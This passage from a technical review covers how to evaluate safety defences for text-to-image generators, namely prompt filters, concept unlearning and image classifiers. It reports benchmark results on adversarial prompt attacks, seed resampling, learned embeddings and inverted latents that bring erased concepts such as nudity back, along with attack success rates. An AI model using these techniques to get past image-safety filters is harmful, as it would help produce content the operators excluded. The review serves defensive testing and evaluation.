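The detector's training should exclude every attack used in the test, and preferably any attack with a similar objective. Setting aside some prompts from a known attack isn't enough, because they can share a length, a position for the added tokens or a type of odd fragment with the prompts used in training. For an unlearned model, at least one of the unseen attacks should use noise predictions.

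The test should also include adaptive attacks and report how the success rate changes as the attacker searches for longer. In GuardT2I's adaptive test, for example, a longer search raised the rate by half. Running the attack with evasion as its only goal is a useful way to check how strong the search is, as the SafeGuider results showed.

Benign prompts should come from people who use image generators, and some should resemble unsafe requests. For nudity, these could include requests for an anatomical drawing, an illustration for a leaflet on breast surgery, or a picture in the style of a Renaissance Venus. For an erased painting style, they could include a request for a picture of a museum that shows the painter's work.

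The tester should report the false positive rate on such prompts separately, because an overall average can hide it. If they make up 1% of benign requests and the detector rejects 40% of them, they add only 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate, even though a medical illustrator who relies on them would find the service close to useless.

### What JailbreakDiffBench found about filters

*JailbreakDiffBench*, which appeared at the 2025 International Conference on Computer Vision, meets some of these conditions. It takes 10,000 benign prompts from DiffusionDB, a large set of prompts that real users wrote for Stable Diffusion, and adds 3,750 unsafe prompts from several sources and 2,000 adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion.

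In *JailbreakDiffBench*, five people labelled each prompt. At least three had to agree on a label, and the remaining cases were settled by discussion. The annotators judged 36.3% of the prompts in I2P to be safe or irrelevant to image safety and moved another 35.1% to a new category, copyright infringement. Of 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, they judged 371 safe or irrelevant. A detector that flags every prompt in these collections is therefore less accurate than the original labels would suggest.

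The next table shows how some of the filters performed. The second column covers all 5,750 unsafe and adversarial prompts, and the third covers only the unmodified MMA-Diffusion prompts.

| Prompt filter | All unsafe prompts caught | MMA-Diffusion caught | Benign prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 15.6% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 43.8% | 70.7% | 0.1% |
| Google Text Moderation | 75.9% | 83.5% | 9.6% |
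| NSFW Text Classifier | 83.5% | 98.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 98.5% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 97.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 99.1% | 54.8% |

*JailbreakDiffBench* ranks the language models highest, and GPT-4o-mini with examples in its instructions has the best accuracy, 87.2%. But 36.5% of the prompts in this test were unsafe, compared with 0.1% in the service with 1,000 attacks per million prompts. If all the attacks in those million prompts resembled MMA-Diffusion's, GPT-4o-mini would catch 971 of them but also reject about 67,000 benign prompts, so only 1.4% of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. OpenAI's moderation service would catch only 707 attacks but reject about 1,400 benign prompts, so about a third of the prompts it flagged would be attacks. An operator who refuses every flagged prompt might well prefer OpenAI's filter despite its lower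 accuracy.

Llama Guard 3 caught none of the unsafe prompts and still had a reported accuracy of 68.1%, almost the same as the keyword list's 68.2%. Its AUROC of 0.661 suggests that its scores carried some information and that the threshold or the setup was at fault. (With 10,000 benign prompts out of 15,750, a filter that accepts everything should reach 63.5%, so the reported figure is also slightly off.)

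GPT-4o's high false positive rate may come partly from its instructions to reject references to famous people and copyrighted artwork. People often name artists in ordinary image prompts, so the model may have applied the rule more strictly than the annotators did.

The benign prompts were probably easy to classify, since the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* describes them as the "most benign" in DiffusionDB. The supplement gives their number as 2,000, but the main paper gives 10,000. The false positive rates in the table are useful for everyday requests but probably too low for medical or art-historical ones.

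The benchmark's developers also tested image filters on 6,000 safe and 5,439 unsafe generated pictures. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the unsafe pictures and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the safe ones. Q16, one of the two classifiers that Schramowski and colleagues used to score SLD, caught 41.0% and wrongly flagged 6.4%. An attack success rate measured with such a classifier can be far too low, at least for content as varied as this.

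They tested the full pipeline on seven generators, using GPT-4o-mini to filter the prompts and an image classifier, Multihead Detector, to filter the images. They ran five attacks on 400 unsafe requests. No attack succeeded on more than 8.25% of the requests, although two got past both filters about half the time. One attack, DACA, uses a language model to rewrite the request in milder terms, which evidently often removes the harm as well. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA's prompts passed both filters in 228 of 400 cases, but only 33 of the pictures were harmful. Counting every pass as a success would have overstated DACA's success rate about sevenfold.

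On every generator, the share of the other three attacks that passed the filters equals the share that succeeded. Either every picture that passed was harmful, or the developers counted passes differently for these attacks, so the pass rates may not be comparable across attacks.

None of the seven generators had undergone unlearning, and none of the five attacks uses noise predictions. The developers plan to add unlearning, among other defences, but for now their results are more informative about filters than about how filters and unlearning work together.

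### The role of the random seed

The success of an attack on a hosted service also depends on the seed. Beerens and colleagues report that adversarial prompts from earlier attacks almost always fail under a seed other than the one used to find them. That fits the low success rates they measured for UnlearnDiffAtk, although less well for nudity than for styles and churches.

A service that chooses its own seeds, and doesn't let users predict them, turns each submission into a new draw. Suppose a prompt works from a share q of starting points. The chance of at least one success in k submissions is

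1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 5%, an attacker needs 14 submissions for a 50% chance of success and 45 for a 90% chance. The random seed therefore delays the attack without stopping it, but the operator can look for repeated submissions, such as the same prompt arriving dozens of times from one account. The service could also derive the seed from the account and the prompt, so that sending the prompt again returns the same picture. An attacker might get around this by changing one harmless word, and benign users could no longer get several versions of a picture from the same prompt.

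Beerens and colleagues also found prompts that bring the concept back under many seeds. Their own attack on Van Gogh's style had a 64% success rate. A prompt with that rate would succeed at least once in two submissions 87% of the time, so choosing the seed gives a service little protection against it.

A test should report the share of harmful images averaged over prompts and seeds, and also how that share varies from prompt to prompt. An average of 5% could mean that every prompt produces a harmful image from one seed in 20, or that one prompt in 20 does so from every seed and the others never do. In the second case the attacker has a prompt to reuse and share.

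Seeds matter for plain prompts too. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* maps the original model's response to different starting noise and shows distinct peaks where the concept appears most strongly. Its unlearning method focuses training on the regions that still lead to the concept, because with random sampling many updates would use noise that doesn't. A test with few images can miss these regions for the same reason. If a prompt brings the concept back from 2% of seeds, a test of ten images will show no failures 82% of the time, compared with 5% for a test of 150 images.

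### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

An operator who combines defences may be tempted to multiply their miss rates. If unlearning fails on 10% of attacks and a detector misses 20%, the product is 2%. The correct calculation is

P(both fail) = P(unlearning fails) · P(detector misses, given that unlearning fails)

The last term equals 20% only if the two defences' errors are independent. Out of 1,000 attacks, unlearning fails on 100 and the detector misses 200. If the errors are independent, 20 of those 100 also pass the detector, so the combined failure rate is 2%, the product of the two rates. If the detector misses all 100, the combined rate is 10% and the detector adds no protection. With a modest correlation of 0.3 between the errors, the combined rate is 5.6%.

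Published results for single defences usually leave a wide range of possible results for the defences combined. In the filter comparison by Zeng and colleagues, the perplexity filter and the embedding filter, each used alone, reduced the number of successful MMA-Diffusion prompts without explicit words from 64 in 100 to 34. If the two filters blocked prompts independently, about 18 would succeed against both together, but the same figures allow anything from 4 to 34.

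Different defences often fail for the same reason. Two filters that check only the words will both accept a harmless-looking prompt that is dangerous because of the generator's associations. An embedding detector and an unlearning method may both cover prompts close to the concept's name and miss the same prompts farther away. An adaptive attacker increases this overlap by keeping only the prompts that pass every check. But the attacker's requirements can also conflict, as evading the detector and producing an unsafe image did in GuardT2I's adaptive test.

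The reliable method is to run the complete system on the same prompts and count the attacks that pass every layer. The tester should also run benign prompts and count the rejections, because each layer can add more. In the separate tests from *JailbreakDiffBench*, GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected 13.8% of benign prompts, and Multihead Detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of safe pictures. If those rates held in the pipeline and the errors were independent, the pipeline would reject about 17% of legitimate requests, which would make its low attack success rates less impressive.

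### Bringing a concept back without a prompt

All of these tests start from a typed prompt, but some services also accept other inputs. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. It tested the last two in both white-box and black-box versions, for a total of five scenarios.

A learned embedding is a trained vector that can be inserted into a prompt. Zhang and colleagues used such vectors to attack AdvUnlearn, but people also use them to teach a generator a particular pet or product. Training minimises the noise-prediction error on a reference picture, as in a noise-prediction attack, but the vector doesn't have to correspond to any typed words. An inverted latent is the starting noise that inversion finds for a given picture. Image-editing tools use it to change part of a photograph while keeping the rest.

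Weng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects and animals from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. They used 150 prompts per object, made from five templates and 30 seeds. They then used an object detector to count the pictures that contained the erased object. In the white-box tests, they fitted the embedding or the starting noise to the unlearned model itself. In the black-box tests, they fitted it to the original model and transferred it to the unlearned one.

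| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Learned embedding, white-box | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Learned embedding, black-box | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Inverted latent, white-box | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
| Inverted latent, black-box | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The figures for inverted latents use an empty prompt, which gave the highest rates. The original model, with nothing erased, scored 96.1% on the plain prompts.

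Receler was trained against adversarial prompts, and in this test Ring-A-Bell did no better against it than plain text, so a tester who used only prompts would have called it robust. But when the attacker had the weights, the same model failed on more than half of the learned embeddings and almost all of the inverted latents.

Some of the success with inverted latents may reflect the model's general ability to reproduce pictures, as in the inversion tests by Rusanovsky and colleagues. This matters less for an editing service, because its users could still alter pictures of content that the operator meant to exclude.

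A prompt filter cannot detect an attack that leaves the prompt empty and works through an uploaded picture or embedding, so an operator that accepts those inputs needs to check them, the denoising process or the finished image. A service that accepts only text and picks its own starting noise is not exposed to these attacks.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence called IRECE. At one step during generation, it uses attention maps to find the regions that respond to the erased concept's name, replaces them with fresh noise and lets the denoiser continue. When the attack used white-box inverted latents and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the share of pictures in which the concept returned from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler.

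### Measuring how far the model is from the concept

A defence that passes an attack-based test might still fail against a stronger attack. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) proposes an audit that uses a plain prompt for the concept instead of searching for adversarial prompts. The auditor adds small corrections to the unlearned model's noise predictions during generation, leaving its weights fixed. An optimiser looks for the smallest total correction that makes the concept appear. The concept counts as present only if two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, both recognise it.

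In theory, the smallest possible correction has a direct meaning. For a random denoising process and an event E, such as "the picture shows a church", the minimum cost is

B(E) = −log P(E)

where P(E) is the probability that the model produces E without any correction. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a cost of about 6.9, and one with a probability of 1 in a million has a cost of about 13.8. Zhu calls this cost a barrier.

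To check whether the barrier predicts anything useful, Zhu generated 1,500 images per model from plain prompts that name the concept, then used classifiers that were not part of the audit to count the images showing that concept. The comparison covered 18 pairs of a concept and an unlearning method, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The nudity results include RECE, a later method that edits the same matrices as UCE.

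| Method | Estimated barrier | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | 88.2% |
| SLD | Near 0 | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

Across the 18 pairs, models with higher barriers tended to fail less (rank correlation −0.76). In all 18 of Zhu's comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier failed less often. Eleven of those comparisons involved SLD, which barely changed the failure rate for nudity and is easy to rank last. The results for the other seven are encouraging, but seven comparisons are a small sample for a new method from a single author.

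The barriers cannot be read as probabilities. If they could, ESD's barrier of 75.5 would mean that nudity appears in fewer than one in 10³² images, but it appeared in about one in ten. The optimiser finds only an approximate minimum, and one barrier fell from 286 to 152 with more computation. Zhu therefore makes claims only about how the methods rank. A low barrier shows that the concept is easy to bring back, but a high one may mean only that the search missed a lower one. ESD's rank may also depend on the version, because the audit used ESD-x weights and ESD's developers recommended ESD-u for nudity.

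The same work shows that the choice of test prompts can mislead. On I2P's 931 sexual prompts, SLD let through nudity in 14.1% of images, about a sixth of its rate on explicit prompts. RECE's rate was 1.4% on both sets. A tester who used only I2P would have concluded that SLD removes most nudity.

The audit can also guide repairs. Zhu used another edit of the same kind to remove the directions corresponding to the failures it found in the UCE model. The nudity rate on fresh seeds fell from 16.2% to 0 out of 1,500 images, which puts the true rate below 0.25% with 95% confidence. Removing the same number of random directions lowered the rate to 1.4%, so the audit's findings account for only part of the reduction. The difference was clearer for churches erased with RECE, where the guided edit lowered the rate from 7.1% to 2.1% and removing random directions raised it to 8.8%.

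These failure rates come from plain prompts, so they don't show how the repaired models would respond to an attacker. Across 31 unlearned models, the absolute correlation between the barrier and resistance to text attacks was 0.74, but a text attack still succeeded against some models with high barriers. Zhu therefore recommends using the audit together with prompt attacks.
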